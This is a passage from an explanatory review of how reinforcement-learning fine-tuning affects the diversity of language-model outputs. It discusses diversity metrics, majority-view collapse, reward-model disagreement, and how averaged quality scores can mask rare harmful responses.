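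Measures of diversity can also move in opposite directions. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, the R1-Zero-Div method raised the Div-Eq measure from 0.42 to 0.99 on a mathematics test, while its score for varied wording fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Readers therefore need to know which measure was used to interpret a claim that training "preserved diversity".

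Variety of values has the least direct evidence here. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people asked about the best way to reduce income inequality split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% between four policies. Their theorem predicts that ordinary training will make a model choose the majority's policy almost every time. But their main experiments measured differences in chat responses, success in mathematics and confidence on factual questions, and a model that is less overconfident about facts doesn't necessarily represent more political views.

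*MaD-RL* (2026) takes a more direct approach when the desired proportions are known. It counts how often a model gives each answer and bases the reward on the gap between those counts and a target distribution, such as the survey's 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Someone still has to decide whose survey to use and whether a model should copy it. A model that described all four policies in every answer would inform each reader better than one that recommended a single policy at random. But a measure that compares separate answers would record almost no variety in the first model's output.

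Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a set, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when the answers were similar in overall quality but people disagreed about which they preferred. If a reward model scores a minority's favourite answers slightly lower, those answers can disappear at a low β, as the weaver did.

### Quality is a poor stand-in for staying within limits

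Most of these experiments measure quality, such as whether a judge prefers an answer or whether a solution is correct. These scores can be high for a well-written answer that explains how to hurt someone and low for a harmless but dull one. A trade-off between diversity and quality is therefore only indirect evidence of a trade-off between diversity and staying within approved limits. The HH-RLHF comparisons that Slocum and colleagues used include judgements about harm, but the reward model combines them with helpfulness in a single score, and the plots show the average of that score.

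Like HaSD's mean alignment score, this average can hide rare failures. In the metaphor example at β = 0.02, the average reward is 0.999 under the ordinary objective. Raising the entropy weight to 0.2 restores the weaver and the glacier and lowers the average only to 0.972. It also raises the insult's share to 0.25%, which would be about 20 insults in 8,000 responses, the number Slocum and colleagues collected for each setting. Most of the drop in the average comes from the weaver's slightly lower score, so a reader of the plot couldn't tell that the insults had returned.

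*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) measures harmful output and variety together. Its model drafts a plan for the meaning of a passage before writing it, and a separate signal steers the plan away from toxic language. At one strong setting, average and maximum toxicity both fell sharply, while the share of unique three-word sequences stayed close to the unsteered model's. Less toxic text therefore doesn't have to be more repetitive. But unique word sequences measure only wording, so the result doesn't show whether steering narrowed the range of ideas. It also doesn't show whether training a model for more variety would make its text more toxic, because the method steers the model as it writes instead of training it on a reward.
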